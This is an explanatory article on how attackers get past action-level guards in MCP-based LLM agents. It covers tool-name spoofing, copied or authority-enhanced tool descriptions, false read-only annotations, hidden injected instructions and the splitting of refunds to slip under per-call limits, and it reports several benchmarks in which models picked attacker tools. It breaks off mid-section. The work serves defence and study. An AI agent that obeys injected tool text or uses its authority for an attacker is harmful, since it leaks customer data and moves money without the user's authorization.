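# Tool-name spoofing and multi-turn privilege escalation in LLM agents whose actions are checked one by one

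## How an agent's tool calls are checked before they run

An LLM agent is an application that lets a large language model (LLM) act on other systems as well as write text. The surrounding software shows the model a list of tools, the model responds with a request to use one, and the software carries it out. This request, known as a tool call, is a structured message containing a tool name and arguments. It may look up a record, send an email or move money. Models make mistakes, and outsiders can steer them, so many developers add an action-level guard, a component outside the agent's model that allows, blocks or escalates each tool call before it runs. Escalating a call means holding it for a person to decide.

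An attacker can get past such a guard without compromising it. In tool-name spoofing, the attacker uses a name or other label to make a call appear to be for a different or safer tool than the one that runs. In multi-turn privilege escalation, the agent's actions over several steps lead to an effect that the user did not authorize, and the guard would often permit each step on its own. Privilege here means what an agent may read, change or send on someone's behalf. Both attacks depend on ordinary features of how tool calls are handled, mainly who writes each part of a call and what the guard can read when it decides.

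### One call from start to finish

For example, a retailer might run a customer-service agent inside a host, the application that collects the available tools and dispatches the calls. The tools come from providers, the parties whose servers offer and execute them. Provider A's server has tools for looking up customers, sending email and issuing refunds. The retailer has also connected provider B's server, which tracks parcels. The retailer's policy lets the agent look up and email only the customer who has written in, and refund up to $100 per order without a manager's approval.

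The host and both servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a host discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. Before that, developers often had to write custom authentication, data conversion and error handling for every service they connected, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025). The standard spread quickly; in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

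Before any customer writes, the host asks each server for its tools, and each server returns a list of tool definitions. Under the *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the tool's arguments. The provider may add a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are short declarations about the tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. The host then copies the definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from. The context now contains provider B's description of its parcel tracker, provider A's description of the refund tool and the retailer's own instructions.

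Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her $40 back. The model emits a tool call that names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount as arguments. The guard checks this call before the surrounding software executes it, so no money has moved yet. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) counts the calls a model attempts separately from the calls the software executes. If the guard allows the refund, the host dispatches the call. The host has a separate client for each connection, and under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) each client communicates with exactly one server, so the host's choice of client determines which provider receives the call. Provider A executes the refund and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes either a reply to the customer or another tool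 call.

| Part of the exchange | Who writes it |
| --- | --- |
| Tool definition (name, description, schemas, annotations) | The provider |
| Standing instructions and policy | The retailer |
| Request | The user |
| Tool name and arguments in the call | The model |
| Decision to allow, block or escalate | The guard |
| Choice of the connection that carries the call | The host |
| Result | The provider, sometimes passing on text that strangers wrote |

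The tool name appears twice in this table. The provider chooses it in the definition, and the model copies it into the call. A guard that relies on the name therefore has only weak evidence about the code that will run. A trusted identifier, which the host assigns to the tool and verifies, is better evidence because neither the model nor an untrusted provider can alter it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the checking of tool calls to the host. Its specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any of them, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. Since the July 2026 version, each request has been independent, with no session at the protocol level (Model Context Protocol, 2026 release post). The full conversation history stays with the host, so when provider A receives a refund call, the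 protocol gives it no record of what the agent just read from provider B. A guard that has to relate the two events must keep its own session state, recording earlier reads, grants, attempts and spending.

### What a guard reads and how it decides

The simplest guard reads only the tool name and arguments, which is enough to enforce a $100 limit on a single refund. The guard also needs the user's request to check whether anyone asked for a refund, and the earlier steps to check whether the same order has already had one. Some guards also read the tool's declared effects. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations describes a host that might approve a call automatically when a trusted server marks the tool as read-only, and ask the user to confirm when the server marks it as destructive. But the provider supplies these annotations, and the specification requires clients to treat them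 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Guards also differ in how they decide, and the most predictable ones apply fixed rules written in advance. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes such a guard, ARM, a proxy between the agent and the tool server that passes every call through four layers of rules in order. ARM forwards the call only if no layer denies it. The weakness of this method is that people have to foresee what the rules must cover. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that its policy leaves out.

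Other developers use a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing and checking agents' actions, gives the example of Llama Guard, which classifies a language model's input and output text. According to the survey, an agent with tools also needs checks on tool arguments, the state of the execution and downstream effects. For example, a text classifier may miss a $40 refund to the wrong account because the request contains no offensive words.

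An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the proposed call and some context and returns a verdict. It can handle cases that no rule covers, but its verdicts are harder to predict, and an attacker may have influenced some of the text it reads. Some guards combine the methods. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, which are a running tool's requests to the operating system. It uses a preset profile to decide familiar calls and an LLM to assess whether each of the others is necessary for the task and safe. The guard stores each verdict for the rest of the run and can extend an approval from one resource to everything under the same parent, such as from a file to its whole folder. This avoids repeated judgments, but the guard then allows accesses that it never judged individually.

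Most of these guards can only allow or block an action. *Kairos* (2026) argues that such a monitor must err towards blocking legitimate work or towards allowing attacks, because it often cannot establish where the content behind an action came from or what the user intended. The paper's monitor can also hold back an action's effect and release it later.

### An LLM judge in detail

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, describe their guard closely enough to serve as a concrete case. They were studying skills, reusable written instructions for a kind of task, and found that harmless skills made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests as well as better at ordinary ones. As a remedy they tested an action-level guard, which they write as a function:

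$$G(x, \tau_{<t}, a_t) \to \{\text{Allow}, \text{Block}\}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $\tau_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action that the agent proposes at step $t$. An LLM judge answers using the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the call's complete arguments, the tool's declared schema and notes on its effects. The judge does not receive the skill text, the benchmark's hidden safety labels or the agent's reasoning, so persuasive reasoning by the agent cannot directly influence its answer.

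The judge either allows a call, which then runs normally, or blocks it before it reaches the tool. A block ends the whole run, so the agent cannot replan. If the judge returns an invalid answer, meets an error or times out, the guard fails closed and blocks the call.

Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on harmful requests to an agent that ran on Qwen3-30B and had skills available. On LPS-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks with MCP tools, the guard reduced the share of runs with at least one executed violation from 66.2% to 20.0%. The share fell from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm, which contains multi-step tasks with online services, and from 86.7% to 44.0% on the simulated household tasks of SafeAgentBench. The attack success rate, which they define as the share of attempts in which the agent completes the harmful objective, fell from 55.4% to 3.1% on LPS-Bench. The guard also stopped some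 legitimate work, lowering accuracy on benign tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

A guard of this kind is clearly worth having, but in these tests the danger was in the user's request, which the judge could read, and the tests included no injected malicious instructions. A spoofed tool would come with a false description in its schema and effect notes, and none of the judge's other inputs would let it compare that description with the tool's code. The judge also receives only the last 20 steps, so it can miss an escalation that depends on an earlier event. Even a recent event helps only if the judge connects it with the current call.

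### The reference monitor

The idea of sending every access through one checkpoint is much older than LLMs. Security engineers call this checkpoint a reference monitor, a concept that goes back to the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must mediate every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

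*Causality Laundering* claims that the ARM proxy is the only route from the agent to the tool server, that it runs in a separate process so the agent cannot change the rules, and that a developer can test each of its four layers in isolation. *Agenra* goes further on verification, with machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core. An LLM judge can also sit on the only route and run in a separate process, but nobody can verify a large neural network this way. Making the judge fail closed protects against its crashes and timeouts, but doesn't protect against a confident wrong answer.

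A check outside the agent's model can block forbidden calls that the model attempts. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested this by requiring a signed, expiring token for high-risk calls. An instruction to the model stated the requirement, and the software that executes the calls separately verified the token. With a forged record in the context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The external check rejected every attempt. As the paper notes, this result follows from how the check was built, so it doesn't measure the models' caution. For the three models that attempted the forbidden call, between 97.5% and 98.2% of authorized deletions still went through.

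Complete mediation is hard to achieve because, as *Kairos* observes, a monitor at the point of dispatch receives only the actions that an agent declares. If a tool described as reading a file also opens a network connection, the connection does not appear in the tool call. *Kairos* therefore monitors all input and output of an isolated agent, and *AgentBouncer* intercepts system calls while the tool runs. Both can catch hidden behaviour on the machine they monitor, but neither can observe what provider B's software does on provider B's own server after receiving the call.

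### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

A monitor can check every access and still allow one it should block. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users did not have. A user who named the billing file as the debug file could therefore make the compiler overwrite the billing records. The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to that file. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, trace the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission to write in the user's directory and a separate permission to update the bills, and the check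 did not consider which one the compiler was using.

A confused deputy, then, is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. An agent with broad credentials fits the description well. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The failure occurs when

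$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

The user is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, so a guard that checks only the agent's permission lets the query through. The retailer has the same problem if a customer asks for another customer's address, because provider A's lookup tool works for any customer in the database.

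The person who misdirects the agent need not be its user. Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes so that a model will follow it as an instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives through the user's input or the system instructions, from indirect injection, which arrives through documents, search results or tool responses that the agent retrieves. The indirect form is hard to avoid in an email inbox, for example, because the agent needs authorization to read messages that may contain hostile instructions, as Surapani and colleagues point out. They treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions from outside text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also distinguishes permission from purpose, since the agent's authority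 is legitimate but the attacker turns it to a use that nobody intended.

### Where the attacker stands

The attacker may be a malicious provider. Provider B writes its tool definitions, runs the code behind them and writes the results, so it controls both how its tools are described and what they do. The attacker may instead be someone who writes content the agent reads, such as an incoming email or a note on a parcel record, and who needs no account with the retailer or access to its systems. The attacker may also be a user, a customer who words the requests and decides how to spread them over the conversation.

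In all these cases, the attacker has not altered the model's weights, the host's code or the guard's policy. *Agenra* uses a similar threat model. Text from an attacker may influence which operations the agent proposes, their arguments and their order, but the agent cannot rewrite the policy or issue approvals, and the monitor and dispatch path must be protected from modification. Even under these assumptions, an honest provider's retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote, and a compromised address directory can return a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. Trusting a provider is therefore not a sufficient reason to trust all the text its tools return.

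Tool-name spoofing is easiest for a malicious provider, because the provider writes the labels. If provider B passes off one of its tools as provider A's customer lookup, the guard may approve the call under the rules for a lookup while provider B's code receives the customer's details. An attacker in any of these positions can attempt multi-turn privilege escalation, which needs no false label. It often ends in a cumulative violation, a policy breach that a guard can detect only by relating the proposed call to earlier events. For example, a guard that only compares the amount in each call with a $100 limit will approve three $90 refunds on the same order, for a total of $270.

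## Tools that carry another tool's name

Suppose provider B, which tracks the retailer's parcels, publishes a second tool named `lookup_customer`, the name provider A already uses for its own customer lookup. MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server. But it does not require hosts to give each tool a verified identity that holds across servers, as Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) note in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. The model can therefore receive both definitions, and the next lookup can go wrong at two points.

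In a selection failure, the model chooses provider B's tool when the user wanted provider A's. In a dispatch failure, the model chooses provider A's tool but the host runs provider B's. A more careful model might avoid the selection failure, but it cannot prevent the dispatch failure, which happens after the model has made its call. A guard that reads the call before dispatch can also approve a correct call, only for the host to run the wrong code.

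### How names come to collide

A host can't treat every duplicate tool name as an attack, because names often collide without an attacker. GitHub and the project tracker Linear both offer a tool named `list_issues`. In the forum post *Cursor not properly scoping MCP tools by the name of the server*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor describes asking for Linear issues and getting a call to GitHub's tool. Organisations also connect the same server twice, for example once for each of two accounts, which duplicates every tool name. Microsoft Research collected nearly 1,500 servers from public registries, and its *Tool-space Interference* lists name collisions first among the issues that make tools interfere with each other.

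Researchers have not settled on terms for these problems. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, criticises earlier studies for using overlapping or inconsistent terms, such as "name collision" and "shadowing attack". *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) uses "tool shadowing" for a misleading description that changes how the model uses another provider's tool, even if the two tools have different names. Here, "name collision" means that two tools have the same or nearly the same name.

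### What a guard learns from the name

Many access rules refer to tools by name. Google Cloud (2026), for example, lets administrators write policies that allow or deny access to specific MCP tools by name. Such a rule makes sense when the administrator knows which server the name belongs to. Problems arise when the host has connected several providers and a guard applies the rule to the bare name, meaning the name as the provider published it.

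| Provider B's tool, where provider A offers `lookup_customer` | What the guard receives as the bare name | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact duplicate: `lookup_customer` | The same name | The rule for provider A's tool also covers provider B's |
| Lookalike: `lookup_customer_v1` | A different name | An exact list of allowed names blocks it, but a looser rule may let it through |
| Different server prefix: `parcels_lookup_customer` | The same name, once the guard removes the prefix | The rule for provider A's tool also covers provider B's |

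When two tools have exactly the same name, calls to them may be identical, because both tools can take the same customer number as an argument. A guard that reads only the name and arguments then has no basis for allowing one call and blocking the other. Replacing its fixed rules with an LLM judge doesn't help, since the judge would read the same name and arguments.

A lookalike is easier to stop because the guard receives a name that nobody approved. But the guard must compare the whole name with the approved ones. A rule that allows everything beginning with `lookup_` will accept the lookalike, and so will a guard that only blocks known dangerous names. An LLM judge, or a person reading an approval request, may mistake the name's ending for a version number.

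Many hosts try to solve the problem by prefixing each tool's name with its server's name. This helps if the guard reads the same full name that the host uses to dispatch the call. However, the full name can be ambiguous. `parcels_customer_lookup` might mean the tool `customer_lookup` on a server named `parcels`, or the tool `lookup` on a server named `parcels_customer`. The host can avoid this ambiguity by passing the server and tool names to the guard as separate fields.

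Server names can also resemble each other. Li and Gao examined MCP servers on npm, a large public registry of JavaScript packages, where developers add endings such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. They found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these are probably innocent, since nobody enforces a naming convention. But they show how easily an attacker could publish a server that a user mistakes for the official one. The host's prefix would then repeat the misleading name.

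### How often models choose the wrong provider

Anbiaee and colleagues measured selection failures, which they call tool-provider misbinding, in a controlled setting with two servers. The legitimate server offered one tool, which fetched a dataset and stored it at a given destination. The attacker ran the other server, controlled only its tool, and had no access to the host, the model, the legitimate server or the network.

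The researchers varied three parts of the attacker's tool definition:

- The name was either an exact copy of the legitimate tool's name or unrelated to the task.
- The description was unrelated to the task, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced". An authority-enhanced description kept the meaning of the original and added claims such as official verification or company approval.
- The input schema was either compatible, so that it accepted the dataset identifier and destination of a normal call, or incompatible, so that it asked for unrelated arguments.

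The combinations make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, numbered C01 to C12. The researchers tested each condition on five models with ten wordings of the same request. Five wordings were ordinary, and the other five stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. They ran each wording five times, giving 50 trials for each condition on each model, or 3,000 in all.

A trial could end in four ways. The client could select the attacker's tool ($A$), select the legitimate tool ($L$), ask for clarification or decline to choose ($C$), or fail to run any tool ($F$). The main measure is the violation rate, the share of trials that went to the attacker:

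$$VR = \frac{A}{A + L + C + F}$$

No trial ended in $F$, so crashes do not affect the results. The researchers identified which provider a client had selected from the server identifier in their own logs, because both tools could display the same name. A guard that reads only the displayed name does not have that identifier.

The table gives the violation rate in percent for the eight conditions in which at least one client selected the attacker's tool or asked for clarification. Clarification rates above zero follow in brackets.

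| Condition | Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C04 | Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| C06 | Unrelated | Authority-enhanced | Compatible | 4 | 0 (22) | 42 (56) | 20 | 50 |
| C07 | Exact | Unrelated | Incompatible | 2 | 0 (2) | 0 (20) | 0 | 0 |
| C08 | Exact | Unrelated | Compatible | 12 | 0 (22) | 60 (22) | 40 | 28 |
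| C09 | Exact | Copied | Incompatible | 0 | 0 (22) | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
| C10 | Exact | Copied | Compatible | 100 | 6 (94) | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
| C11 | Exact | Authority-enhanced | Incompatible | 4 | 0 (24) | 2 (52) | 18 | 56 |
| C12 | Exact | Authority-enhanced | Compatible | 96 | 26 (74) | 70 (30) | 100 | 100 |

A duplicate name alone (C07) led to a violation rate of between 0% and 2%. But when the attacker also copied the description and offered a compatible schema (C10), GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 selected the attacker's tool in every trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected it in 84% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 6%.

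Of the three parts, the schema had the most consistent effect. C09 and C10 differ only in the schema, and the average violation rate across the five models rose from 0% to 78% between them. This is unsurprising, since a tool that cannot accept a dataset and a destination is a poor match for a request that mentions both. The name also had a large effect when the other parts fitted. C04 and C10 differ only in the name, and the average rose from about 4% to 78%, so C07 does not show that duplicate names are harmless. An attacker can often copy the rest of a definition too, because many servers are open source. Li and Gao collected 52,539 servers from four registries that link to outside code, and more than 99% of them were in public GitHub repositories.

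In C10 the two tools had the same name and description and accepted the same arguments, so the models had almost no basis for choosing between them. Random guessing would have sent about half of the calls to the attacker. Three models sent 100% of them, which suggests that some constant feature of the set-up, perhaps the order of the tools in the list, settled the choice. Anbiaee and colleagues treat the client as a black box, so their results don't identify the cause. The 100% figures are good evidence that these clients could not recognise the right provider, but not that they prefer attackers. In half of the trials the request stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, and these three models still sent every call to the attacker.

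### Failures without a shared name

Some models also chose the attacker's tool when its name was unrelated to the task. In C06, the tool had a compatible schema and a description that included unverified claims of approval. DeepSeek V3 selected it in 50% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%, Qwen3.7 Max in 20% and GPT-5.4 in 4%. In C04, where the description was a plain copy without those claims, only DeepSeek V3 ever selected the tool. The claims therefore had a large effect on some models even without a shared name.

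Requiring unique names, one of the remedies Shen and colleagues list for this class of threat, gives a host only limited protection. This requirement would stop the exact duplicate in C10 but not the tool in C06, whose name is unique. A guard with an exact list of allowed tools would still block the C06 tool, unless someone had added it to the list.

The result did not depend on one word. It persisted in repeat tests with five different unrelated names, though the size of the effect varied. GPT-5.4's violation rate in C06 averaged 24.8% over the five names, against 4% in the main experiment, but was zero for one name and substantial for another. DeepSeek V3 averaged 69.6%. Changing the wording of the authority-enhanced description mattered less. Over five versions, the average violation rate in C12 was 98% or more for GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3, 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.6%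 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Asking for clarification

Claude Sonnet 5 handled the ambiguity differently from the other models, asking for clarification in 94% of the C10 trials and 74% of the C12 trials. It never automatically selected the legitimate tool in either condition. Asking is much safer than silently choosing the attacker's tool, but it leaves the decision to the user, who needs to know which provider supplies each tool. If the host displays the two tools with identical names and descriptions, the user has no more information than the model did.

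The researchers also repeated requests to check whether each client made the same choice. In C10, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool every time, so a host could not catch this error by running the selection twice and comparing the answers.

An attacker may also publish several tools at once. Anbiaee and colleagues tested three, five and ten attacker tools in the conditions with a copied name. Where the client did not allow duplicate names, they gave the extra tools nearly identical ones. In C08, Qwen3.7 Max's violation rate rose from 40% with one tool to 100% with ten. GPT-5.4's rate in C09 rose from 0% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked more questions, and its clarification rate reached 100% in C09 and C11. More tools did not always help the attacker. DeepSeek V3's violation rate in C08 fell from 28% to 0%.

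The experiment covers one harmless task with one legitimate tool, so the rates could be quite different for an agent with fifty tools or a task such as issuing refunds. The five models include older ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. With only 50 trials per cell, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, assuming the trials are independent. The experiment also had no action-level guard behind the model, so it measured how often a wrong call would reach a guard but not how often the guard would catch it.

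### Lookalike names in a larger benchmark

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests lookalike names on a wider range of tasks. It has 65 user tasks in ten areas, such as travel and academic search, with 304 benign tools and more than 400 malicious ones. In a name collision, the attacker names a malicious tool by adding an ending, such as a version number, to a legitimate tool's name.

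Calling a lookalike tool does no visible damage by itself, so the benchmark combined this attack with a second one. The lookalike returned a false error message with instructions to perform some harmful action before the tool would work. The attack succeeded only if the agent called the lookalike and then carried out the action. The average success rate across nine models was 16.25%, the lowest of the benchmark's 12 attack types. Rates ranged from 6.25% for Qwen3 30B to 35% for the smaller Qwen3 8B.

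Since success required both steps, the models must have called the lookalike in at least 16.25% of cases on average, and possibly in many more. The false error message had an average success rate of 43.42% when the agent had no benign tool to choose. When Zhang, Li and colleagues combined it with a promotional claim in the tool's description, the rate was 33.61%, about twice that of the lookalike name. Anbiaee and colleagues likewise found that a description can attract more calls than a name. All nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

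### When the host runs the wrong tool

Li and Gao found a dispatch failure in Cursor. They installed four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and compared the call the model returned with the call the host then made. They ran each experiment five times for every available pairing of a host with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These tests were enough to show that the fault existed, but not to estimate how often it would occur in general use.

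When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor added each server's name as a prefix before it showed the tools to the model. The model could then tell them apart and return the full name of the one it chose. But Cursor ignored the prefix when it dispatched the call, and always ran the tool from whichever of the two servers came first in the user's configuration file. In one logged example, two servers offered `send_email`, and the model chose the second server's tool but received a reply from the first server.

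This fault defeats even a guard that reads full names. Suppose the retailer's host had this fault and listed provider B before provider A. The model requests provider A's customer lookup by its full name. The guard finds that name on its list of approved tools and allows the call, but the host sends the customer's details to provider B. The guard's log then records a call to provider A that never happened. To prevent this, the host must route the call by the same identity that the guard checked, or the guard must inspect the call after the host has chosen the connection.

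An attacker could not count on this fault, because calls go to whichever server comes first in the configuration file. If a user adds new servers at the end of the file, calls would go to the older servers instead of a newly installed malicious one. The fault is dangerous even without an attacker. In a forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, one user reported running root-level commands, which have full control of a machine, on several servers, and said that Cursor sent commands to the wrong one.

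People are more likely to notice that a call went to the wrong server when the two tools have different schemas. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user wanted to read a file from the note-taking program Obsidian, but Cursor sent the call to GitHub. GitHub's tool required an additional argument, so the call failed and the user found the problem. When both connections run the same server software, the schemas match and the wrong server can carry out the command without an error.

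Li and Gao reported the fault to Cursor, which acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. According to the forum thread *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, the fault was still present in version 2.2.44, built on 24 December 2025. Someone replied there that it was a known issue and that the team was working on a fix. In *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, someone later replied that version 2.3.21 had fixed it, but that all the confirmations came from people with local servers, which run on the user's own machine, and that the fix might not cover remote servers. A user then reported the fault in version 2.3.41, built on 16 January 2026, in *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*. These accounts conflict, so it would be unwise to assume that every kind of connection is safe. A user can check by connecting two harmless servers that offer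 the same tool name and seeing which one responds.

All four hosts had a related weakness. After a user removed a server, the conversation history could still contain the names of its tools, and the model sometimes generated a call to one of them. None of the hosts checked that the tool still existed before trying the call. These calls failed in Li and Gao's tests, but if another server had since registered a tool with the same name, a host that looked up tools by name alone could have run that tool instead.

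### How agent frameworks treat duplicate names

Many developers build their hosts with an agent framework, a code library that handles the exchange between the model and its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether these frameworks add any protection against a malicious server. They compared 11 frameworks and a baseline, the plain OpenAI API, across 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

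In each test, the agent received a harmless request and had access to two servers. The legitimate server offered tools for reading files and making web requests, and a shared folder contained a planted secret. The malicious server offered tools with hostile definitions or responses, most with hidden instructions in their descriptions. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a call that served the attacker's goal, or if a monitoring server received a request. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the monitoring server received the secret itself in only 12.1% of those.

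In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks, refuses to register two tools with the same name from different servers, so it blocked all 14 before the model received anything. These blocks covered 250 of the combinations and lowered its attack success rate to 16.6%. Nine of the other configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Without the 250 blocked combinations, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, so it seems to have had no other advantage. The comparison is rough because the other configurations' rates include the scenarios with duplicate names.

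Shaikh and Montaruli describe the protection as incidental, since Pydantic AI doesn't examine what the definitions contain. The test counts a registration error as successful resistance, even though the agent never starts the user's task. A malicious provider could presumably disable an agent by publishing a tool with a name already in use. Legitimate users run into the same restriction. In a forum post titled *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*, a user of the automation platform n8n reports connecting two copies of the same server and getting an error that asked for the tools to be renamed. The user had already given the two connections different names, but n8n compared only the tool names.

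The study gives less information about how the other frameworks handle duplicates. For LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, the researchers combined the two servers' tools themselves and kept the malicious definition whenever names collided, because the frameworks' own connectors would otherwise fail or drop one of the definitions. The results for these five in the 14 scenarios therefore reflect that choice. Anbiaee and colleagues isolated the effect of the name, but this study did not, because its tools with copied names also carried hostile content.

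One scenario put a line break and a hidden comment into the tool's name. The model provider's interface rejected the name as invalid in seven frameworks, and the AG2 framework rejected it with its own check. Restricting the characters in a name is a simple way to stop attackers from inserting such text, but it doesn't stop them from giving a tool another tool's ordinary name.

Attack success rates depended much more on the model than on the framework, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was also low, at 1.9%, but that is no reason to expect it to recognise the right provider. Most of these attacks depended on the model obeying a suspicious instruction, which a well-trained model can learn to refuse. A copied tool definition need not contain any instruction, and in Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment with copied definitions, Claude Sonnet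 5 could rarely do better than ask for clarification.

The four organisations that Shaikh and Montaruli contacted rejected all five of their reports, and none accepted responsibility for the problems. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP software development kit said that hosts should review tool calls. In practice, this leaves the developer of each host to decide what happens when two tools share a name.

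Some hosts have already changed their behaviour. Zed (2025), another code editor, released a fix in July 2025 for a fault that stopped tools from working when two servers used the same name. Other products let the operator choose the names. Cloudflare's *Tool and prompt aliases for MCP server portals* (2026) describes how a company that connects outside servers through Cloudflare's portal can rename their tools and rewrite the descriptions without changing the servers. The retailer could use this to give provider B's tool a unique name, so a guard behind the portal would no longer depend on the name that provider B chose. But provider B would still control the code, so the new name would only describe what the retailer believes the tool does.

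## False labels and definitions that change after approval

Suppose the retailer has given every tool a unique name, and its guard reads the same full name that the host uses to dispatch the call. The guard can then distinguish provider B's parcel tracker from provider A's tools, but the name is poor evidence of what the tracker does. To judge what a tool does, many guards rely on a declared property, such as "read-only" or "low risk", and provider B may have written the declaration. If it is false, a dangerous call can pass the guard under its correct name. This is still tool-name spoofing, because a label makes the call appear safer than it is.

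### What the MCP specification says about annotations

MCP has included these declarations since March 2025, as annotations in a tool definition. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false hints. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations gives the default value each hint takes if the provider leaves it out.

| Hint | What "true" declares | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
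| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside parties | True |

Under these defaults, a host assumes the worst about a tool without hints, so a malicious provider gains nothing by omitting them. It can instead mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the host may then skip the confirmation step.

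The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification should prevent this, because its latest version still tells clients not to trust annotations from untrusted servers. But each client decides which servers to trust. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The final text is a compromise that treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client choose how much weight to give it.

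According to the post, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. The rule therefore has little effect in the retailer's case, because the retailer installed provider B's server and the host would accept that server's annotations.

A host can still use an untrusted annotation to make a check stricter. If provider B declares that a tool is destructive, asking for confirmation does little harm even if the declaration is wrong. If B declares that the tool is read-only, the host should still ask for any confirmation it would otherwise require. For firm guarantees, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a tool in a closed environment with limited access).

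A misleading display title in an approval request could persuade someone to approve the call. That person may have little other information, since no MCP client showed the other annotations in its approval prompts when the post appeared in March 2026. The post seems to underestimate this risk, because it treats the title as a smaller concern whose worst result is a bad name on the screen.

### Hiding dangerous tools from the agent

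Some developers try to avoid the problem by removing dangerous tools from the list that the model receives. An agent can't call a tool that is missing from its list, even if it obeys every instruction an attacker has planted. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine one such design, their own earlier Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). They conclude that hiding tools doesn't remove the need for trust, because the gate decides what to hide by reading each tool's contract. A contract is a structured declaration of what the tool needs, does and risks:

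$$t_i = (d_i, R_i, E_i, c_i, \rho_i, \alpha_i)$$

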